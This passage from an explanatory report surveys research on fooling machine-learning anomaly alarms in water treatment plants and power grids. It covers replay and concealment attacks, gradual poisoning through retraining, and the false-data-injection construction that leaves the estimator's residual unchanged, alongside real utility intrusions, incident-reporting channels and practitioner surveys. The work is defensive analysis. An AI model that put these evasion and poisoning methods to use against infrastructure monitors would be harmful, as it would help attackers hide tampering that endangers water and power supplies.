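| Level and outflow replayed from yesterday | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 | yes |

In the second row, the nearest readings that obey the rule are 5, 4 and 1. Each differs from the reported value by 1, so the error is 1. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can hide half the increase, and one who also controls the outflow meter can hide all of it. Replaying old readings fails here because yesterday's inflow was 4 and today's is 6. Power grids use a similar check, but with known equations instead of a learned model.

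### The concealment study

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of evasion attack on an autoencoder alarm in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. They assumed the attacker was already inside the plant's network and could alter readings on their way from the controllers to the central system. The false values had to fit with the readings the attacker couldn't change, and the attacker had to calculate them before the next reading was due.

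The study used two datasets on water distribution, the stage after treatment. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 variables and 14 attacks. WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore, from which the study used 82 sensors and 15 attacks. The table gives the alarm's recall, which is the share of readings it flagged among those taken during an attack. The white-box attacker knew the alarm's model and threshold. The black-box attacker knew neither and trained a separate autoencoder on data recorded during normal operation to make the false readings look ordinary.

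| Readings the attacker could change | Method | BATADAL recall | WADI recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | replay of old readings | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | white-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those from one controller | replay of old readings | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those from one controller | white-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those from one controller | black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

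An attacker who controls every reading needs no machine learning, because replaying an ordinary day's readings works at least as well as any other method. The new methods are useful mainly to an attacker with partial control. On WADI, the white-box attacker cut the alarm's recall to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 readings. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls about 95 percent of the readings, but in their own results, replaying one controller's readings on BATADAL still lowered recall to 0.36.

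They also ran the alarm live on WADI. It detected four of five physical manipulations when the researchers didn't hide them, and none when they altered all the readings. In seven hours of normal operation, it gave two ten-minute false alarms. The test was short, but at that rate operators would get about seven false alarms a day and might soon ignore them.

Authenticating every sensor's signal would prevent this kind of tampering between the sensor and the alarm, much as a digital signature protects a medical scan. However, many plants use decades-old equipment that can't support authentication.

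### The SWaT testbed

Most other research in this area uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that engineers from Singapore's water agency helped design. It purifies about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, including fine filtration and reverse osmosis. Its main dataset contains readings from 51 sensors, pumps and valves, taken every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and researchers carried out 36 attacks over the last four.

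SWaT is real equipment, so it gives better evidence than a simulation. But a week of normal running includes no change of season and little wear or maintenance, all of which matter for an alarm in a working plant. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a case in which readings from one testbed drifted so much between two recordings that an alarm trained on the first was useless on the second.

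Attacks are also far too common in the data. They take up about 12 percent of the four-day recording, while a working plant may go for years without one. If an alarm checked readings every 15 minutes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the normal ones, staff would see about one false flag a day and perhaps never a true one. Because so many researchers have used the same 36 attacks, a good score may also partly reflect their familiarity with them.

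### Do the alarms learn the physics?

Developers hope that an alarm will learn how water behaves and so flag physically impossible readings. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested this on four published detectors by replacing the readings during attacks with crude fakes. The simplest fake held each sensor's reading constant at its long-term average, which a person watching the screen could notice.

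| Type of detector | Data | Recall before | Readings held constant | All readings replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one tank level | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined from all readings | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Forecast of one pressure reading | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Classifier trained on normal and faulty runs | simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second row shows how such a detector can fail. Many of its rules apply only when something changes, such as a pump switching on. When every reading stays constant, those rules don't apply, and the detector treats a plant under attack as idle.

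Erba and Tippenhauer describe the fourth detector as resilient. It recognised constant and random readings, but a full replay reduced its recall to zero. It also had an easier task, because it had only three simulated sensors to monitor and could learn from examples of faulty behaviour. The researchers had to rebuild the second and third detectors from published descriptions, so the original versions might have done somewhat better. They couldn't reproduce the second detector's published results on SWaT.

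### Adding fixed rules

Real plants also have rule checkers, which contain relationships written by engineers rather than learned by a model. One SWaT rule requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the first tank's level falling to a set point. In Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the attacker had to get past both a learned alarm and these rules. The attacker was an insider who could alter all the data and knew everything about the learned model.

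The largest alterations cut the learned alarm's accuracy from 89.40 to 28.84 percent on SWaT and from 71.36 to 32.23 percent on WADI. But SWaT's rule checkers caught 88.12 percent of the altered inputs, which brought overall accuracy back to 86.11 percent. The researchers then adapted the attack by repeatedly checking whether an altered input broke a rule. The adapted version passed the rules and reduced accuracy to 39.56 percent. Real intruders would find this harder because they would have to test the rules without setting off an alarm.

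These accuracy figures don't show that the attack hid much. Under the largest alterations, the SWaT alarm's recall barely moved, from 0.86 to 0.84, while its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.12. The alarm still flagged most of the attack but also flagged much of normal operation. These false alarms could help an attacker if staff respond by switching the alarm off, but they don't conceal the attack. Altering only the sensor readings, and by much less, hid more of the attacks, reducing recall to 0.53.

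Jia and colleagues also trained separate models to recognise altered data. These worked almost perfectly on alterations like those in their training data but often did no better than chance on others. WADI had no rule checkers to test, and the study didn't examine whether any of the attacks could damage a plant.

### Corrupting what the alarm learns from

Because readings drift, some operators would need to retrain an alarm regularly on recent data. Kravchik and colleagues studied a poisoning attack that exploits this retraining. Their attacker controls one sensor and reports values with errors too small to set off the alarm. After retraining on these values, the alarm accepts them, so the attacker can report larger errors the next time. Eventually it accepts a reading that shows a full tank as nearly empty.

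The researchers simulated seven of the SWaT attacks, all aimed at overfilling or draining a tank. When the alarm checked only two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler of their two poisoning methods succeeded in all seven cases, using 1 to 11 batches of false data. When the alarm checked 30 readings together, the method succeeded in six cases, using 5 to 39 batches. In the seventh case, it succeeded easily at the usual alarm threshold and failed only when the researchers halved that threshold.

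Longer sequences and tighter thresholds therefore make poisoning slower, which gives staff more time to notice a faulty sensor. Tightening the threshold caused no extra false alarms on SWaT, but it probably would cause some at a plant with more drift. The attacker in these tests also knew the model and its retraining schedule in full.

In the newest study, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack readings labelled as normal to stored SWaT data, then trained 11 kinds of alarm on it. Careless record-keeping could cause the same mislabelling. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. The last column is calculated from the largest drop in F1 they report for each model, across contamination levels from 1 to 10 percent.

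| Alarm | F1 with clean training data | Worst F1 with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder that reads single moments | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Distance to similar past readings | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Principal component analysis, a simpler form of compression | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest, a set of random decision trees | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The alarm that scored highest when trained on clean data lost half its score when 1 percent of the training data was contaminated. A utility that can't be sure its archived data is clean might reasonably prefer principal component analysis, which scores slightly lower on clean data but loses little with contamination and trains in under two seconds.

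The drops are probably this large partly because of how the test was designed. A budget of 1 percent is about 2,800 attack readings, or one for every 20 seconds of attack in the dataset. For most of the models, the researchers split the data at random, so the test contained other moments from the same attacks, often only seconds from the planted readings. The alarm had in effect learned that those attacks were normal. An outsider planning a new attack would rarely have recordings of it to plant. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that their planted data is a tool for comparison, and that results from one testbed may not apply elsewhere.

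### Training on generated samples

Developers could also train the alarm on artificial attacks. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered SWaT attack records to produce 112,480 new samples, then trained three models on those samples and normal data. They report 95 percent accuracy on the recorded attacks.

As with card fraud, a model can have high accuracy and still miss many attacks, because 88 percent of the test records were normal. The best model missed 19,840 of the 53,900 attack records, or 37 percent. A random forest missed all of them and was still 88 percent accurate. The paper lists the random forest's recall as 1.0 because it calculates recall on the normal records.

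The best model raised no false alarms, which would matter to a plant's staff. But the generated samples came from the same attack recording that the researchers used for the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect unfamiliar attacks. They also did not test whether the trained models could withstand new inputs designed to fool them.

### How intruders got into water utilities

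Water utilities suffered many real intrusions in 2026, and the attackers used much simpler methods. In April, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and three other federal agencies warned that Iran-affiliated attackers were disrupting equipment at drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026). A larger wave followed in late July. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes attackers who reached internet-exposed controllers and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Utilities lost the ability to monitor equipment and sometimes to control it. Some reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

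The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 targeted water systems in July. *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (SecureWorld) reports that they were in at least 12 states and that attackers usually got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water, so CISA must mean disruption at a national scale. In December, *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the attackers had compromised hundreds of US facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. Investigators suspect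 groups linked to Iran, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions a learned alarm at an affected utility, so there is no evidence that the attackers evaded one. They had little need to, since operators locked out of their controllers already know something is wrong. An alarm that relies on those controllers for its data might also have stopped working.

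Attackers have used false readings to hide an attack before. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, changed their speed while sending normal-looking data to the monitoring system. The April warning on water and other infrastructure also mentions "the manipulation of data", but the part quoted by The Washington Times (2026) doesn't say that the false data fooled a model.

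The FBI and EPA recommend mostly ordinary defences, including taking controllers off the public internet, using strong passwords and setting the physical switch that blocks changes to a controller's program. They also tell utilities to practise running equipment by hand. In Minnesota, where attackers targeted at least 30 systems over two days, utilities shut down the control computers and sent staff to run the equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*.

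A learned alarm would be more useful against a less obvious intrusion. After staff noticed discrepancies at several sites, at least one organisation found that someone had altered its controllers' programs. If such a change made pumps behave oddly while the sensors still gave accurate readings, an alarm might detect it before staff did.

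## Power grids: false measurements that pass the consistency check

Power grid control rooms have long caught bad readings by checking them against known equations that relate them, whereas an alarm in a water plant has to learn from data how its readings fit together. But an attacker who knows the grid's equations can falsify a set of readings without changing the result of the check.

### Estimating the state of a grid

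Grid operators need to know how much power each line is carrying and whether the rest of the grid would cope if a line or generator failed. Meters at substations report voltages and power flows, but some are inaccurate and some stop reporting. The control centre therefore collects more readings than it needs, and software finds the state of the grid that fits them best. The state is the voltage and its timing at each junction, or bus, from which the software can calculate every flow.

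Losing the state estimate is dangerous even without an attacker. In August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry found that a regional coordinator's state estimator had been out of effective use for most of that afternoon, and that alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed.

Engineers often use a simplified linear model:

$$z = Hx + e$$

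Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the state and *e* is the meters' errors. The matrix *H* gives how much each reading changes when each part of the state changes. Its entries depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

Suppose two identical lines leave a power station side by side, each carrying *x* megawatts. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total, so *H* = (1, 1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate, written *x̂*, is the one that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the values the model predicts:

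$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + 2z_3}{6}$$

The remaining gaps, *z* − *Hx̂*, are called the residual. The software raises an alarm if the residual's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, here 0.5.

| Readings | Values | Estimate | Size of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0 | no |
| Third meter raised by 2 | 10, 10, 22 | 10.67 | 1.15 | yes |
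| Meters raised by 1, 1 and 2 | 11, 11, 22 | 11 | 0 | no |
| Ordinary meter errors | 10.1, 9.9, 20.2 | 10.07 | 0.18 | no |
| Ordinary errors, then raised by 1, 1 and 2 | 11.1, 10.9, 22.2 | 11.07 | 0.18 | no |

In the second row, the model predicts readings of 10.67, 10.67 and 21.33, so each meter's reading differs from its predicted value by 0.67. In the third row, the readings fit a false state exactly.

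### Why the false readings leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size. If the attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c*, they add *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

$$(z + a) - H(\hat{x} + c) = (z - H\hat{x}) + (a - Hc) = z - H\hat{x}$$

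This is the same as the old residual, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too, however large *c* is. Existing methods for handling several related errors at once missed the attack too, because they all used the same residual test to detect errors. The attack resembles the loan fraud in which the attacker recalculates the instalment to match a false loan amount.

The attacker needs to know *H* and control enough meters. Power companies normally keep the grid's configuration secret, though Liu, Ning and Reiter warn that an attacker could obtain some of it elsewhere. The configuration also changes whenever operators switch a line in or out, so an attack based on an old version of *H* will usually leave a detectable residual.

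Protecting a meter limits the attack because the attacker can't change its reading. In the example, protecting the third meter means 2*c* must equal zero, so *c* is zero and no hidden attack exists. Protecting either of the other meters would also work.

Larger grids are harder to protect. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses, 1,122 meters and, in the linear model, 299 unknowns. An attacker who controls any 824 of the meters can always find a hidden attack, by their formula of meters minus unknowns plus one. Far fewer are often enough:

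- With a random 30 percent of the meters, the attacker could find some hidden attack about 60 percent of the time. On a test grid with 118 buses, this was about 10 percent.
- To shift one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount, the attacker needed 10 meters in most cases.
- At the grid's weakest point, 4 meters were enough to cause some hidden error.

To rule out every hidden attack, the operator must protect enough meters to determine the grid's whole state from those meters alone. This takes at least 299 well-chosen meters, about 27 percent of the total. Protecting fewer can still block the easiest attacks if the operator chooses the meters based on their role in the equations.

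These results apply to the linear model, but real estimators often use the full nonlinear equations, for which *a* = *Hc* is only approximately right. The simulations also didn't cover whether a false estimate would lead operators to cause a blackout.

### Learned detectors and learned attacks

Readings that satisfy the equations can still be unusual, for example by showing a combination of flows that rarely occurs in the grid. Researchers therefore trained models to recognise false data from the readings. These detectors work well against the 2009 attack but can fail completely against false readings generated by another model.

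In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained five detectors on attacks of the 2009 kind, using a simulated 14-bus grid. They then replaced the readings with the output of a neural network trained on past measurements. Building the network requires those measurements but not the grid's equations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

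| Detector | F1 on the 2009 kind of attack | F1 on generated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.999 | 0 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 0 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.563 | 0.092 |

The residual test also missed all the generated readings. The median error in the estimated flow on the most affected line was 4.9 megawatts, about 16 percent of the line's flow, compared with 0.3 megawatts in normal operation. An operator could easily overlook an overload of that size on a line near its limit.

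But the generated readings fit the equations too well, because a network trained to reproduce past measurements learns their predictable part and tends to leave out the random meter errors. On the 14-bus grid, the residual score (the sum of squared gaps, each scaled by the meter's usual error) was normally about 41, and the alarm threshold was 56.9. The generated readings scored about 8. The usual test flags only high scores, so Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit, which raised F1 from 0.003 to about 0.97 and required no examples of attacks.

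In an earlier paper, *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), the same researchers tested a two-sided limit against three published types of generated attack. This limit detected up to 99 percent of the false readings, while the usual test detected at most 5 percent.

The lower limit also keeps working when operators switch lines, which changes the normal pattern of readings. A detector that learned from raw readings scored 0.750 on the grid layout it had trained on and zero on others. A small model that used only the residual score averaged above 0.98 on new layouts of grids with up to 118 buses.

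This defence is promising and needs little extra computation, since control centres already calculate the residual. But F1 fell to about 0.64 when the simulated meters' errors were correlated, as they might be on a real grid where meters share equipment. The two-sided test also flags about 5 percent of normal readings, which would give operators about 14 false alarms a day if the estimator ran every five minutes.

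An attacker who knew about the lower limit could also try to make the false readings less tidy. Liu, Wu and Liu did not study attackers who adapt in this way. The lower limit does not help against the 2009 attack either, because that attack leaves the real meter errors in place. An operator would need a separate defence against it, such as protected meters or a detector trained on that attack.

Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, studied an attacker with less access, who may control only some of the grid's sensors and doesn't know its layout or which detectors it uses. A model learns approximate relationships between power and voltage from the sensors' past readings, then alters readings in ways that roughly fit those relationships. The researchers simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of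 real hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator, and let the attacker control 10, 30, 60 or 100 percent of the sensors.

Across those four cases, the attack evaded ten learned detectors an average of 84.28 percent of the time and the usual residual test 83.45 percent of the time. It also distorted the control centre's estimate of where demand was by an average of 22.31 percent, on the researchers' own measure. These averages include a case where the attacker controls every sensor, so they probably overstate what an attacker who controls only a few could do.

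An attack that has to last is harder to hide, as with hiding a road sign throughout a car's approach. This one would pass ten independent residual tests in a row only about 16 percent of the time, but consecutive readings on a real grid are related, so the real figure may differ. The attack also alters genuine readings instead of replacing them, which probably preserves the meter errors that generated readings lack. Liu, Wu and Liu tested their lower limit only on readings that a model had replaced entirely, so it may not catch this attack.

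### Load forecasts and learned controllers

Operators decide which power stations to run partly from demand forecasts, which depend heavily on the weather. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) showed in simulation that false temperature data could raise or lower a machine-learning model's demand forecast. The attacker didn't need to know the model or have access to the grid's meters, so protecting the meters wouldn't help, but comparing data from several weather services might. Grids keep spare capacity in case forecasts are wrong, and this would cover the error from a small attack but might not cover a large one on a very cold day.

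Learned controllers choose actions on the grid, such as switching lines. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked programs that had won a competition to run a simulated grid. The attacks worked with and without knowledge of the programs' internals, and adversarial training made a controller more resistant. On a real grid, a false reading would be most dangerous if such a controller could act on it without approval. Separate software that enforced fixed limits on the controller's actions would reduce the harm even if the false reading went undetected.

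### What attackers have done to real grids

The best-documented attacks on electricity systems directly interfered with equipment and computers. The table compares the attacks in Ukraine and Poland with a more recent case in Britain.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | took over controls at three regional distributors and opened circuit breakers | about 225,000 customers lost power, for up to about six hours |
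| Ukraine, December 2016 | used malicious software to open breakers at a substation near Kyiv | part of the city lost power for about an hour |
| Poland, December 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | damaged controllers and communications equipment | grid companies lost contact, but generation continued |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | tried to erase data throughout its network | security software blocked the attack |
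| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system | a short outage, with no loss of heating |
| Britain, July 2026: small power plant | not made public | the plant was offline for four days |

There is no public evidence that false measurements deceived a state estimator or a learned model in any of these attacks. In Ukraine in 2015, an operator watched the cursor move across the screen as intruders opened breakers. The intruders did not need to falsify the readings, because they could cut the power before anyone stopped them. Staff restored supply by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

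In Poland, the grid companies lost readings from the affected farms rather than receiving false ones. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, attributes the loss of contact to damaged controllers in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). An estimator can cope with some missing readings if enough other meters still work. The full version of the report adds that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, became public only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

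Less is known about the British case. According to Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, the Telegraph blamed hackers linked to Iran, but the government has not formally attributed the attack and says the wider energy system was never at risk. A former government security adviser quoted by Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, said nothing had been made public about how it happened. False data can't be ruled out, but no evidence so far suggests it was used.

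Attacks on energy companies continued in December 2026. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported a new campaign against the energy sector by CyberAv3ngers, the group that experts blame for earlier attacks on US water utilities (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*). In Kyiv, hackers defaced the website of the city's electricity distributor during long power cuts. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, attributes the cuts themselves to Russian strikes on energy infrastructure.

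An intruder who can already open breakers gains little from false measurements that satisfy *a* = *Hc*. They would be more useful to someone who wants the grid to keep running on a wrong estimate, such as a trader trying to shift electricity prices. Researchers have studied this use of the 2009 attack. Such an attack could go unnoticed for much longer than a blackout, so its absence from public records is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

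## What incident reports and surveys can show

A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened unless the people keeping the records would have noticed an attack and had a place to record it. Banks, hospitals, vehicle companies, airlines and utilities all have official channels for reporting incidents, but in most of them an attack on a machine-learning model would be recorded as some other kind of incident, or not at all.

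### What each sector's channel would register

| Channel | Who must report | What triggers a report | Place for a manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports (US) | banks and other financial firms | a suspicious transaction, usually of $5,000 or more | a box for cyber events and a written account, but nothing about models |
| Device-event reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | manufacturers, importers and hospitals | a death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | codes for software and security problems, but none for a misled model |
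| Crash reports for automated vehicles (US) | companies named in a federal order | certain crashes with the system on at impact or in the 30 seconds before | written account only |
| Aviation occurrence reports (EU) | pilots, controllers, engineers and their employers | an event that could endanger an aircraft | satellite interference, including spoofing, but not learned models |
| Electricity incident reports (US) | grid operators and larger utilities | a cyber incident that disrupts or compromises important control systems, or an attempt at one | a description of the attack method |

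Banks file reports when they suspect illegal activity. If a bank's fraud model passes a stolen-card payment, the bank may learn of the fraud weeks later from the customer, and its report will describe the theft rather than the model's score. In a 2024 alert, FinCEN asked banks to include a set phrase in reports involving deepfakes so that investigators could search for them. Outsiders can't search the reports because US law keeps them secret.

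The FDA's database depends on someone connecting a bad outcome with a device. If an intruder erases a tumour from a scan, the radiologist who reads it sees a normal scan and has nothing to report. The database also excludes chatbots that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. The main record of the Utah pilot is what Doctronic sends the state.

Crash reports miss most of what attackers have done to cars so far, such as stranding a robotaxi with a traffic cone or making a car slow down for a false speed limit, because the cars didn't crash. Even after a crash, the company might not learn that someone had altered a sign unless an investigator went back to look at it.

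Aviation reporting does best, partly because regulators ask about spoofing specifically. Aircraft also record GPS losses automatically, and IATA's figures from these recordings show that airlines report only a small fraction of the losses. No other channel in the table has a comparable independent record to check its reports against.

Electricity companies must report some attempted attacks as well as successful ones, but they won't know to report false readings that pass the consistency check. A 2022 US law will require water utilities to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect.

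### Two public catalogues

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Shanghai face-check fraud, specifically covers attacks on AI systems. Its *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies as of September 2025. EC-Council, a security training company, has since counted 57 and describes them all as "real-world". That description is misleading because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research group, says its new cases come from real attacks or from realistic exercises in which testers play the attacker.

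Roughly ten of the 33 cases were real incidents, and researchers or hired testers carried out the rest. About half of the ten involved fooling or corrupting a model. The others included a tampered software package and stolen access to AI services, which are ordinary computer crimes against AI companies.

ATLAS now also grades each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. These grades apply to single steps in an attack, so they can't be read as a count of successful attacks. For example, MITRE ATLAS (2026) grades acquiring public AI models and datasets as "realized", although this step alone doesn't fool an AI system.

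Who contributes also affects which cases are included. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for the latest expansion, which added more than 20 case studies. Five of the organisations are banks, one is a hospital company, and none is a carmaker, an airline, or a water or power company.

MITRE also runs a private exchange where anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data (MITRE, 2024). Companies are more likely to be candid under those terms, though the public can't see what they share.

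The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, is much broader. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The database holds well over a thousand incidents, many of them about people using AI to deceive others rather than attacking AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for incidents caused by adversarial examples, the optimised inputs common in research, and reported in February 2023 that they had found none. Because the database relies mostly on news coverage, their result mainly shows that no such attack had made the news. The search also predates most of the AI assistants that can now read email and act on it.

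### What practitioners say

Surveys can reach incidents that never became public, but only if somebody noticed them.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms, five in healthcare and two banks. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, three organisations said yes, 22 said no, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. (The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28, but its table supports 22 of 25.) When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose physical attacks, perhaps because none of the organisations ran cars or drones. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing emails and malware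 than about attacks on models, which the analyst said looked "futuristic".

These answers measure worry and preparation. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced someone circumventing their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17 percent, said yes. That number shrinks quickly once the descriptions are sorted:

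| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other computer crime, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. In the third, job applicants tailored their applications to a screening system. In the clearest poisoning case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five descriptions mentions gradients. The sample included too few people from finance or transport to estimate a rate for either sector.

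In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their AI systems. Only 4 percent described a system open to white-box evasion, while 35 percent described one open to black-box evasion. About 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5 percent of respondents reported a number in that range. Real attackers therefore tend to face a problem that is either much harder or much easier than the one researchers study.

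The survey also asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and spread so widely that the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Few respondents probably knew how likely they were to notice one.

### Cheaper routes or unnoticed attacks

Nobody disputes that documented gradient-based attacks by criminals are extremely scarce. The disagreement is over why.

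One explanation is that these attacks may not be worth the effort. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that someone with white-box access has usually broken in already and has easier ways to do harm. They also argue that attacks work less well without that access, citing an experiment in which success fell from 100 percent with full knowledge to 33 percent or less with imperfect knowledge. Of the eight prominent "real-world" cases they reviewed, most of them from ATLAS, only the Shanghai fraud was clearly the work of criminals.

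People can also beat models without any optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. In a real company, the model is rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Facebook's spam defence has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

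Raff and colleagues turn the cost argument into a rule for defenders. Let *A* be an ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all mistakes cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

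$$z < A\,p$$

With 95 percent accuracy and one attack in every 100 inputs, the most accuracy worth giving up for robustness is 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, one attack in 10,000 inputs justifies nearly the same sacrifice. Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They say banks and governments are likely exceptions to their advice, and expect attacks on models to eventually become the cheapest route for attackers as ordinary security improves.

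The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody notices. A successful evasion looks like a normal input, and Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on models. A company that can't see attacks will set *p* too low in the rule above. Apruzzese and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but say at the end of their presentation that they can't prove it yet.

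The first explanation is more convincing for card payments than for scans or grid measurements. Cardholders complain about money they didn't spend, so most successful frauds are eventually discovered, even if the model didn't flag them. A patient whose tumour has been erased from a scan doesn't know to complain, and neither does an electricity customer who pays a manipulated price.

Random audits could help show which explanation is right. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by some reliable means, which puts an upper limit on *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks. The chance that *n* random checks find no attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 5 percent for 3,000 checks and *p* = 0.001. A lender that verified 3,000 randomly chosen applications and found no manipulation could therefore be fairly confident that the true share was below one in 1,000. If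 the audit instead found many unreported attacks, the second explanation would be right. The check has to be independent of the model, such as a call to the applicant's employer. A hospital that digitally signed its scans could check every one automatically.

An audit would find manipulation but wouldn't show how the attacker designed it. To investigate that, a bank could examine the scores of frauds that got through. If thieves are trying to evade the model, those scores should cluster just below the threshold. The bank could then rescore the same payments with a second, separately trained model. Changes computed for one model usually lose part of their effect on another, whereas a plain disguise, such as an ordinary-looking purchase on a stolen card, should get past both. No bank has published such a comparison, although banks already hold most of the data needed.

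### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who attacks | What they can change | What stands before harm | Real attacks documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and credit models | card thieves, dishonest borrowers | choice of card, purchase details, stated income | card blocks, investigators, document checks | fraud is constant; no public case of an optimised attack on a live model |
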